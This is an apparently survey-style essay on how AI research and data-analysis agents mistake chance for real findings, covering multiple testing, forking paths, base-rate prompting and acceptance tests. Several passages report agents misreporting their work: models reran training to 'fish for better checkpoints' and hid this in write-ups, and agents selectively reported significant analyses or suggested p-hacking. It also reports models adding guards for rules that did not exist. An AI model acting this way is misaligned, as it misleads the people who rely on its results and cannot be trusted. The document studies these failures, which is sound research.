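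In Nakayashiki's experiment, neither of these two models was misled by the lessons it drew from bad luck. So a model can treat one failed call as ordinary variation and still report a chance result as a finding when it has a whole dataset to search.

The open request explains much of the difference from the shuffled-data results. Running 15 independent tests on pure noise produces at least one significant result 54% of the time, and running 41 does so 88% of the time. The agents did what was asked, but they didn't adjust their p-values for the number of tests they ran. When models in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) could only vary how they estimated a single effect chosen in advance, repeated search raised the false positive rate much less, from 5% to about 10–12%.

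Some agents corrected for multiple testing, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents had looked at the data before deciding which tests to count. Suppose an agent scans 40 relationships, formally tests the five that look strongest and finds a p-value of 0.008 for one of them. The corrected p-value is 0.04, which is significant, if the agent counts only the five formal tests, but 0.32 if it counts all 40 relationships it scanned.

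A person's full search is hard to reconstruct, but an agent can start again from the same prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. They then calculate

λ = P(agent picks the analysis, given a favourable p-value) / P(agent picks the analysis).

Multiplying the reported p-value by λ gives, by Bayes' rule, the probability of a p-value at least that low among the cases in which the agent picks that analysis. If the agent picks it twice as often when the result looks good as it does overall, λ is 2 and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. If the agent always picks the same analysis, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

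The agents' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. On survey data about immigration, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not.

### Many defensible analyses of one dataset

Even when the question is fixed, an analyst has to decide which rows to keep, how to measure each variable, what to adjust for and which model to fit. These choices, which statisticians call forking paths, can lead an agent to a spurious result even if it reads every p-value correctly.

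Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied this with Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6. One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The prompt stated a belief in favour of immigration for half of the agents and against it for the other half. Both versions asked for a rigorous analysis without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its final report.

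The two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigration. Among human research teams with opposing views on immigration, the gap was 2.8 points. Miao and colleagues then randomly reassigned the immigration figures among countries and survey years. This removed any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes but left the rest of the data intact, and it avoided most of the odd rows that full shuffling creates. The two agent groups' estimates still differed by 0.8 points (p = 0.000001).

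All the agents in that test had the same shuffled dataset, so a chance association in it can't explain the difference between the groups, which must come from the agents' choices. The difference doesn't show how many agents reported a significant effect, so it isn't a false positive rate.

The records of all 100 models per agent show that the two groups' average results were nearly the same in the first round. The gap widened as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose a final model. In one case, two agents saw almost the same small negative association. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt took it as evidence for its view, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

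Reading the final reports would usually not have exposed this. A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked by majority vote. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, by Fa and Culjak (2026), gives a smaller example with data on vitamin D and depression. An agent that had to find a link obtained a p-value of 0.0006, and an agent that had to find none obtained 0.855.

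The second agent presented an imprecise estimate as the absence of an effect, so its result is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. The first agent estimated that depression scores fall by 0.045 points for each 10 units of vitamin D. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% interval ran from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes that estimate.

Agents' results also differ when nobody gives them a belief or a desired answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. For the one about trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of this spread came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points.

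Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. The disagreement shrank sharply once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao found that the agents were largely imitating those reports. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore poor evidence that a result is real.

### What the Agentic Bootstrap adds

If many defensible analyses exist, a reader needs to know whether the reported one is typical. Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value. For a reported result t₀, it is

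m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)},

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. While a p-value describes how a result would vary with new data and the same analysis, an m-value describes how it varies with new analyses and the same data.

The Agentic Bootstrap estimates how much uncertainty comes from the choice of analysis. It runs agents with favourable, opposing and neutral prompts, collects every model they fit, and removes those that fail review. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 models at a total cost of about $100, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so for this question the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents.

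Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If those analyses were typical of the agents' models, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant ones. Significant results tend to lie at the extremes anyway, so it is fairer to compare the 40% with the agents' own significant results, of which 16.7% had an m-value below 0.05.

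Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting, but some of it may have arisen because people used a wider range of methods than the agents did. An unusual method can give an unusual result without any selection. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and Gao and Xiao also found that agents explored a narrower range of methods than people.

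The list of options can also be too narrow. Miao and colleagues had their agents vary seven kinds of choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when agents had more freedom, about a third of the choices the researchers recovered did not fit a fixed list, and at least one of these changed the conclusion.

A high m-value also doesn't rule out noise. Every analysis uses the same sample, so if that sample contains a strong chance association, most of the defensible analyses may find it. The Agentic Bootstrap can show when a result depends on an unusual choice of analysis, but only new data can show that the association arose by chance in the sample.

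### Research agents that rerun until they get a good score

An agent that runs experiments can both generate data and select from them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a language model. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs. The best of these runs will look like an improvement even if the method does nothing, as will the highest-scoring version in a self-modifying system.

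Fable 5's method did not improve performance, but its write-up reported a gain that came from these reruns. The write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention them at all.

The noise doesn't seem to have fooled the models. Both recognised in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the intended task, but they leave open how much was deliberate and how much was confusion. Either way, a person or another agent that read only the write-up would have no way to discount the gain.

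## How much depends on the wording of the task, and does stating base rates help?

Data-analysis agents mostly answered "no" on shuffled data when asked a specific question, but reported significant results in 54 to 98% of cases when asked for a compelling finding. Models may have a general bias towards finding patterns, or they may be complying with requests that presuppose a pattern.

The two explanations predict different results. If the bias is general, models should also invent patterns under neutral wording, and any conspicuous feature of the data might prompt them to do so. If models are complying with the request, they should stop inventing patterns when the wording is neutral, but report one when the request presupposes it, even if the data has no notable features. They should also overlook real effects when asked to show that nothing happened. A developer can address compliance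 by rewording the prompt, which takes minutes, but a general bias would need different training or outside checks.

The evidence so far is mixed. Most models stopped inventing rules for random number series once the prompt allowed the answer "random". But GPT-5.2 rated loosely related events as probably connected even though the scale included "uncertain".

### A rule that did not exist

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two explanations fairly well. A model had to improve the harness of a game-playing agent. It read the logs of 12 four-move games on a board of 16 squares, which marked every move as legal or illegal. The model could then switch on any of four guards, small programs that run around the agent. One repaired malformed moves, one only added notes to the board, one blocked moves off the board, and one blocked "a special-rule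 violation".

The special-rule guard targeted illegal castling. The program that generated the games could not produce this violation, so the researchers added it by hand only when they wanted a real one. Fixed code, not another model, checked whether the games contained a violation. Switching on the guard when they contained none was a false positive.

The instruction called the logs "failing games" and asked for the guards that would remove the failures. It also told the model to remove any unwarranted guard, and the model could choose no guards from the menu. Each of the five models did 12 runs per condition.

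| Games in the log | Instruction | Runs with the special-rule guard on |
|---|---|---|
| All legal, no square repeated | Presupposes failures | 0 of 60 |
| All legal, some squares repeated by coincidence | Presupposes failures | 15 of 60 |
| The same, plus a note that the rules are complete | Presupposes failures | 0 of 60 |
| The same, without the note | Neutral | 0 of 60 |
| All legal, a repeated square planted in 4 of 12 games | Presupposes failures | 13 of 60 |
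| All legal, moves sharing a column, a diagonal or the corners | Presupposes failures | 0 of 180 |
| Some illegal castling | Presupposes failures | 60 of 60 |

In one of the 15 false positives, GLM-5.1's explanation was that the agent had broken a rule that "a cell cannot be played twice". The game had no such rule, and every move in the log was marked as legal.

Chance alone would produce about as many repeats as the models' logs contained. If four moves fall at random on 16 squares, the probability that at least one square repeats is 1 − (15/16 × 14/16 × 13/16), or 33%. That is about four games in twelve, and the logs contained three to five such games.

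The presupposing instruction had an effect only when the games contained a suggestive pattern, and that pattern had no effect under the neutral instruction. The pattern also had to resemble a rule that the models knew. Repeated positions matter in real board games such as chess, while moves that share a column usually don't. A model that expects a failure seems to look for the most likely one, based on its background knowledge.

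The result comes mostly from one model. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 false positives, Qwen3.7-max three and DeepSeek V4 Pro one, while the other two models produced none. Three additional models produced only two false positives in 36 runs. GLM-5.1's drop from false positives in 11 of 12 runs to none is far too large to be chance, but the other four models' combined drop from 4 of 48 runs to none could be chance. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

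The note about complete rules also has limited practical use. According to the note, a legal move broke no rule, "stated or unstated". That wording nearly gives away the answer. To write an equivalent note about a tool that has timed out, a developer would already have to know that the tool was not broken.

Neutral wording did not always keep out the special-rule guard when a model worked in a repeated loop. In each round the model could propose guards to add, and the loop never removed any. The instruction no longer mentioned failures, and the prompt showed a perfect score of 12 out of 12, but models still added the guard in 11 of 60 runs within four rounds. Five of those runs used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had never chosen the guard for all-legal games outside the loop.

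Wang and colleagues think the role itself created the pressure, because the model's job was to propose additions. Some additions may have been precautions rather than signs of false beliefs. One model wrote that it was adding guards "preemptively", and there was little reason to leave out the special-rule guard, since it changed nothing in legal games. When the loop accepted a guard only if the model cited a game with a real failure, it never accepted the special-rule guard.

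Emphasis in the evidence mattered much less than the instruction. In a separate task with two kinds of real failure, Wang and colleagues gave eight models the same facts but made one kind more prominent. This changed the share of chosen guards that matched that kind by only 2 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 8). Removing the facts about one kind of failure changed the share by 55 points.

The researchers also nearly reported a false positive. In a security version of the test, models built defences in 59 of 60 runs on data that supposedly contained no attacks. A review found that some of the text was real attack code, so the defences were justified. After the researchers fixed this and another flaw, models built defences in 20% of runs when the text contained words such as "password" and in 15% when it did not, a difference that chance can easily explain.

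### Asking for an effect, or for none

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a request could push conclusions in either direction. They gave 14 models simulated hospital prices from before and after a series of mergers. The mergers raised prices by 7 to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others. They asked the models either to "determine the effect", to show that prices rose, or to show that they did not. Each model ran 15 or 30 times with each prompt on the same data.

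The most accurate models tended to estimate a larger effect when asked to show a rise, and they estimated a smaller one when asked to show none. The reduction was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. A general bias towards patterns can't explain why these models reduced their estimates of a real effect when the user wanted none, so the result favours compliance as the explanation.

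Allen and Peterson conclude that more accurate models are often easier to sway. Their measure may exaggerate this, because it is the proportional drop in a model's estimate between the neutral prompt and the prompt asking for no rise. If a weak model misses the rise under the neutral prompt, its estimate has no room to fall, so the model counts as perfectly stable.

Whether coding agents will search for significant results can depend on how the request is worded. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying such searches, summarises a test of this by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026). In 640 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct, but they complied when asked for an "upper-bound" estimate. This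 request told them to try alternative approaches and report the most significant result, so they wrote loops that ran many versions of the analysis and ranked them by significance.

The agents picked the most significant result because the request told them to, not because noise had fooled them. The danger is that someone may later read that result as an ordinary estimate. The package's developers ran automated searches with a budget of 60 analyses on simulated data with no effect, and found a significant result in 33 to 97% of cases, depending on the type of study. They recommend that an agent compute the upper bound but label it as the maximum of a search, which seems better than refusing or reporting it without that label.

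Asking an agent to search for a result that supports a hypothesis may change its verdict more than its estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex with an instruction to select, from several defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significant in the expected direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, but chance could explain both increases. Claude Code's verdicts changed more than its estimates. In one run, it loosened its threshold to count a p-value of 0.10 as support.

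Models also respond differently to the same request. Gunsilius and colleagues asked models for the most statistically compelling result in data from a well-known minimum-wage study. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

Seeing an expected answer can influence an agent even when the instructions don't ask for that answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks with missing data or code, where the correct response was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code and Codex gave this response every time. When the folder contained the published paper, Claude Code gave it only 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to take the number from the paper instead. Ten tasks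 is a small sample, but Claude Code's decline is large.

### What base-rate prompting adds

Base-rate prompting adds information about how likely a result was to occur by chance, which removing a presupposition does not provide. The prompt can state how often an event happens by chance, how reliable its source is, or that "nothing changed" is an acceptable answer.

Here is an example of our own, using the numbers for the unreliable tool in the first section. A typical prompt might be:

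> The invoice service has failed. Find the cause and change the plan so that this does not happen again.

A base-rate version would be:

> The last call to the invoice service failed. When the service is working, 13% of calls fail at random, and one failure does not make another more likely. Before this call, there was a 1% chance that the service had broken and would fail every time. The backup succeeds on 60% of calls. Decide which service to call next. Keeping the current plan is an acceptable answer, and so is changing it.

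The first version implies that the failure has a cause worth fixing. The second gives the agent all the information it needs to work out the answer given in the first section, which is to stay after one failure and switch after two.

Telling the agent that it may change nothing removes the presupposition that a change is needed, but doesn't help it tell a broken service from a working one that failed by chance. Stating the 13% failure rate helps with that, but the agent also needs to know the 1% chance of a fault. Without that figure, it could badly overestimate the chance of a fault after a single failure.

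We found no test of a complete prompt like this in an agent with noisy tools, but several experiments are relevant to parts of it. Allowing a model to do nothing is not always enough. The menu in *Phantom Guardrails* let the model choose no guards, but GLM-5.1 still switched on the special-rule guard in 11 of 12 runs.

Giving success rates alone can also fail. Nakayashiki's readers had them in every log, and some still switched to the worse tool after reading a lesson. The lessons did less harm when the log also included a statement that failures were independent, and when the writing instruction allowed the answer that nothing needed to change. These results make the approach promising, but they don't show how much each piece of information would help outside his two-tool setting.

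### Do models use a base rate they have been told?

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. An agent neglects the base rate if it knows that a service rarely breaks but declares the service broken after one failure.

Some models can use base rates well when the task calls for it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested two models in a scenario about doctors and nurses. The models used base rates quite accurately in their own reasoning, but they judged a person who did the same in an equivalent scenario to be incompetent and immoral. The judgement may reflect a moral objection to stereotyping rather than a statistical error, but it shows that how a model treats a base rate can depend on the question.

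Models can also give a base rate too much weight. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text after being told what share of the texts came from AI. By Bayes' rule, raising that share from 50% to 90% should multiply the odds that an AI wrote any given text by nine. In five of six model families, the base models, which are text predictors, gave the share too little weight, while the versions post-trained to be assistants gave it too much.

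The size of the change depended on the model and on how the share was worded. The post-trained models also gave more extreme answers in general, so part of the overweighting may be ordinary overconfidence. If an agent similarly gives too much weight to a stated 1% base rate of faults, it will be slow to conclude that a service has broken. Telling models to pay more attention to base rates could therefore make some of them worse.

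In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) found that models responded more weakly to prior information when tested on records of intensive-care patients. Raising the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90%, with the current evidence fixed, raised the models' new estimates by 26.2 percentage points.

If the new evidence favoured neither outcome, the estimate should have risen by the full 80 points. In a single case, a rise of 26 points would be right only if the evidence favoured one outcome over the other by a factor of about 25. However, the earlier figure was a judgement about the same patient, not a population rate. Discounting an old judgement somewhat is reasonable because a patient's condition can change.

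Zeng and Zhang also found that models responded more strongly to signs that a patient was getting worse than to equally strong signs of improvement. An agent with the same tendency would give more weight to a failed call than to an equally informative successful one.

Prompting did not restore reliable updating in their study. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated court cases, where all the models deviated from Bayes' rule even when instructed to follow it. Giving a model the result of the calculation is probably more reliable than telling it to follow Bayes' rule.

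### General advice to avoid bias

Some debiasing prompts contain no figures and only tell the model how to think. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from four companies on classic psychology questions. Ten of these concerned beliefs, including some on base-rate neglect. Without a debiasing prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

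The most successful prompt, which told the model to think of itself as a rational investor, made the answers only modestly more rational. Adding useful information to this instruction did not reduce the biases. These results cover several biases together, so they are weak evidence on base-rate neglect alone. All the models are also now old.

Bini and colleagues also provide some evidence of a bias that doesn't depend on a loaded question. They showed models a series of numbers, described it as a "stable random process", and asked for forecasts. In the series, each value was

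x_t = μ + ρx_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is random noise and ρ is the share of the last value that carries over into the next. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made forecasts that implied a higher ρ than the true one. For example, if ρ is 0.2, a value 10 points above average should raise the next forecast by 2 points, but a model that perceives a ρ of 0.6 will raise it by 6. It treats too much of a random jump as lasting. Larger models' forecasts implied a ρ close to the true value.

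Warnings against a named bias have had mixed results. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias.

| Family | Example | Effect of the debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the option listed first | 40.5% improvement |
| Social | Assuming a stereotype when information is missing | 5.9% improvement |
| Information processing | Preferring a product because of the order of presentation | About 1% worse |
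| Judgement | Base-rate neglect, anchoring on an irrelevant number | 4.4% worse |

The judgement result is a reason for caution about the prompts, but it doesn't show that they made base-rate neglect worse, because the judgement family also covers anchoring, sunk costs and status quo bias. An answer in this family counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the same question without the biasing cue, so a model could be consistently wrong and still score well. Huang and colleagues also appear to have compared the debiasing prompts with prompts that encouraged the bias, not with the plain questions.

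A debiasing prompt can also contain bad advice. In a later experiment, a prompt meant to reduce judgement biases included the statement that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". This may help a model resist a misleading anecdote, but past performance is often the best evidence an agent has when choosing between two tools. A model that followed the advice would be more likely to neglect the base rate.

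Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias without a prompt. They compared the models' activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) under prompts that encouraged and discouraged a bias, then subtracted the difference while the model generated its answer. This reduced biased responses by 26 to 32%. Llama's performance on other benchmarks barely changed, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the method targeted judgement biases. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

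### Can the new wording hide a real fault?

A prompt that makes an agent less likely to invent faults may also make it more likely to miss real ones. *Phantom Guardrails* offers some reassurance, since the models in the loop with the neutral instruction added both necessary guards in all 60 runs on games with real failures. But the bad moves were labelled in the log, so the models did not have to tell a fault from noise. In a real log, the same error message can come from a random timeout or a broken service.

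Allen and Peterson's experiment shows the risk more clearly, since asking models to show no price rise led them to underestimate a real one. Developers should therefore present "nothing changed" as a possible answer without suggesting that it is the expected one.

We found no study of noisy feedback that measured both false alarms and missed faults for the same base-rate prompt. A suitable test would give an agent many tools that had just failed, some because they were broken and others by chance. The experimenter would record how often the agent abandoned a working tool (a false alarm) and how often it kept a broken one (a missed fault), with and without the base rates in the prompt. If false alarms fell and missed faults rose by a similar amount, the prompt would only have made the agent more reluctant to abandon tools.

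### When the stated rate is wrong or out of date

An agent that calculates correctly from a wrong base rate can still choose the worse option. Suppose the prompt gives a 0.1% chance that the invoice service has broken, when the true chance is 10%. After two failures, the agent calculates a 6% chance of a fault and keeps using the service. With the true base rate, the chance of a fault is 87%, so the next call has only an 11% chance of success, compared with 60% for the backup.

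Understating the noise in the prompt can lead to the opposite mistake. If the prompt says a working service succeeds 99% of the time, but the true rate is 87%, one failure will seem to raise the chance of a fault from 1% to 50%. The agent will switch to the backup, which succeeds 60% of the time, even though the main service has an 81% chance of succeeding on the next call.

A base rate that was once correct can also become wrong. Suppose the service has a 1% chance of breaking on any given day, and nobody has called or repaired it for 30 days. The chance that it has broken is now 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. One failed call raises this to 73%, so the agent should switch at once. If its prompt still gave the chance as 1%, it would stay.

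A useful prompt therefore includes the date of the base rate and the number of runs behind it. If the service has changed since then, the agent should give the old rate less weight, just as the learner in the first section moves its estimate further when volatility is high. The harness can also recalculate the rate from recent calls, although a rate based on few calls will be noisy.

Models may not notice when a stated figure is wrong. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models a table of how much each guard had helped. With an accurate table, the models removed useless guards 94% of the time, only slightly more than the 88% when they took a second look without a table. When the table falsely listed a working guard as having no benefit, they removed it 96% of the time.

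## Do statistical tools and acceptance tests stop the errors?

A prompt that gives the right base rate still leaves the calculation and the decision to the model. Developers can hand the calculation to statistical software, but the agent still chooses the data and the test, interprets the result, and may not use the software at all. They can hand the decision to the harness by building in an acceptance test. The harness then runs the test and keeps a change only if it passes, whatever the model concludes.

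Correct arithmetic is not enough to prevent these errors. The agent that Rewolinski and colleagues tested on shuffled data had statistical software but still sometimes read a high p-value as evidence of an effect.

### How often do agents choose and run the right test?

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents use such software. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks drawn from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching material. Each task gives the agent a dataset and a question but no method. The agent explores the data, writes and runs code in the statistical language R, then reports a p-value and whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The 222 hard tasks either need a method with more demanding assumptions or have a flaw planted in the data, such as extreme values.

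The researchers scored each answer in two ways. One score counts correct verdicts. The stricter one also requires a p-value close to that of the reference analysis. To compare two p-values, they convert each to

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2),

the number of standard deviations from zero at which a bell curve gives that p-value, and require a difference below 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.03, an agent can report anything from about 0.008 to 0.05.

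| Model | Easy: correct verdict | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: correct verdict | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B (the same Qwen model after training) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4 did only slightly better on the hard tasks than a coin flip, which would give the correct verdict half the time. Runs without a readable answer count as wrong, which may explain why DeepSeek scored below 50%. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

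In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. It identified a few extreme values but fitted a straight line anyway, and those values produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant association.

The strict score probably understates the agents' ability because it compares their work with a single reference analysis when several may be defensible. The verdict score combines false positives with missed effects, so it does not separately measure how often the agents mistake noise for a real effect.

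### What training changed

To train Fisher-R1, Miao and colleagues had a language model write simulations that each produce a dataset and analyse it with a suitable method. This gave them 8,642 tasks with known answers, including some with no effect. Two Qwen models first learned to imitate 3,851 analyses in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the data and checked assumptions before choosing a method. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models mainly for p-values close to the reference values.

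After training, the smaller model's strict success on P-Bench rose from 29.2% to 49.9% in a comparison of one run per task. Much of this gain came from a drop in operational failures, from 43.5% of runs to 8.5%. Among the other runs, strict success rose only from 51.7% to 54.5%. This comparison may understate the trained model's improvement, since the tasks it newly completed could be harder ones. Wrong methods fell from 21% to 7% of the runs without an operational failure. Tasks with planted data flaws remained difficult, and strict success on them rose from 12.1% to only 23.1%.

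Each task in P-Bench tests one hypothesis, so neither the benchmark nor the training covers multiple testing.

### Correct numbers and a false conclusion

A harness can prevent an agent from miscalculating without preventing it from searching for a lucky result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users. The model chooses which procedures to run, and fixed code computes every number in the tables and figures. A report tool rejects any report with an empty section or a table it can't trace to an analysis.

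Even so, in several sessions the agent recommended ways to reach significance, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result. A 28-day experiment contains four separate weeks, so even if the new version does nothing, there is a 19% chance that at least one week will be significant at the 5% level. The experiment also contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods, and checking all of them makes a false positive even more likely. The fixed code would compute each result correctly, and the report tool would accept it.

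Daley and colleagues now audit finished sessions for such searches. They recommend basing launch decisions on measures, success criteria and a duration that the experimenter fixed in advance. They don't report how many sessions were affected.

Written instructions give less protection than code. Meta's agent has 97 skills and loads those that seem relevant to a request. If it fails to load one, it can't follow the instructions inside, and no error message appears.

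The agent also gave noticeably fewer correct answers on a question forum, where no report template applied. Daley and colleagues take this as the clearest evidence that the template helps. But the comparison is weak because forum questions may be harder.

### Accepting a change only after enough wins

*PACE* (2026) introduces an acceptance test, also called PACE, to replace the usual rule of keeping whichever version scores higher. The test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough:

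1. The harness gives the current version and the candidate the same question.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, it discards the question as a tie.
3. If only the candidate is right, it records a win. If only the current version is right, it records a loss.
4. It keeps a running stake E, which starts at 1. A win multiplies E by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is the share of the stake bet each time.
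5. It accepts the candidate once E reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false commit. If the questions run out first, it rejects the candidate.

The paper uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins. Each loss raises that minimum.

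| Losses | Wins needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |

Comparing the versions on the same questions removes the variation caused by some questions being easier than others. Questions on which the versions tie provide no information about which is better.

### Why repeated looks are safe

Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test and stopping when the result looks good raises the false positive rate. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the rate is about 14%.

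The betting test avoids this problem. If the candidate is no better than the current version, a win is no more likely than a loss. With equal chances, the average stake after one bet is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the same as before, and no stopping rule can raise the average above 1. If the harness stops when the stake reaches 20, and a useless candidate gets there with probability q, the average final stake is at least 20q. Since that average can't exceed 1, q is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the harness checks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

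### What PACE accepted and what it missed

In the experiments, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems. Another language model proposed one change to their prompt per round, and the harness tested each change on the same 40 questions. In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. The table shows averages over three runs.

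| Model size | Changes kept by the usual rule | Changes kept by PACE | Accuracy change under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 0.3 | −4.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 0.3 | −3.1 points |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0 |

Between 72 and 100% of the changes that the usual rule kept did not improve accuracy on 120 separate questions. But the extra changes did not always do harm. Accuracy fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the fall had a standard deviation of 7.0 points between runs, so it could be chance.

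A test that rejects everything would also do well here, so a second experiment started with a prompt containing a harmful instruction, which the proposer could remove for a real improvement. Over five runs each with the two larger models, PACE accepted that one change and nothing else. The usual rule kept about three changes per run, 30 to 42% of which were false. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early.

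Simpler tests did almost as well in both experiments. A paired test with a fixed number of questions also found the real improvement, and it accepted fewer than one change per run when there was no real improvement to find. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using any proper test. The betting version also allows stopping early and doesn't require choosing the number of questions in advance.

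PACE's main weakness is that it rejects some real improvements. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, the agent gained 14 points under PACE and the full 18 under the usual rule. Most published improvements are far smaller than 18 points. If two versions disagree on ten of 40 questions and the candidate wins eight of them, it is 15 points ahead, but PACE would normally reject it because the stake would end at only 6.4. A useless candidate with ten disagreements can pass only by winning the first eight, which happens 0.4% of the time, so with this few questions the test is much stricter than its nominal 5% limit.

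More questions don't always solve this. With a bet of 0.5, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that is five points better might win 12.5% of all questions and lose 7.5%. It would then win 62.5% of the disagreements, so its stake would tend to shrink slowly, and the harness would probably reject it however many questions it used. A bet of 0.25 suits this candidate better, but reaching the threshold would typically take about 95 disagreements, or 475 questions. The sample-size formula for comparing self-modifying systems has the same difficulty with small gains.

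The 5% limit also applies to each change, not to a whole run, so it would allow up to five false commits on average among 100 useless candidates. The proof assumes that a useless candidate has no advantage on the test questions. If the proposer has adapted its changes to those questions over many rounds, a candidate may do better on them without being better in general. *PACE* relies on experiments to address this possibility, and they covered only prompt changes in one family of small models.

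### Checking for harm elsewhere

A change can bring a real gain on some tasks and do damage on others. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an acceptance test for lessons. The harness tries each lesson temporarily on three sets of tasks: tasks it should help with, similar tasks where it might be misapplied, and tasks the agent already solves. It stores the lesson only if the average gain on the first set is large enough and the damage on the other two is small enough. If a useful lesson fails because it is too broad, the harness narrows the conditions for using it and tests it once more.

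With this gate, harmful updates made up 3.6% of those the agent stored. The gate would probably also catch many lessons drawn from bad luck. For example, the advice in Nakayashiki's experiment to start with the less reliable tool should lower the success rate on new tasks. But the basic rule compares observed averages with fixed thresholds, so an unhelpful lesson can pass by chance if the test sets are small. Tang and colleagues derive confidence bounds to address this. The method also needs an automatic way to check success on every test task, which many agents in ordinary use don't have.

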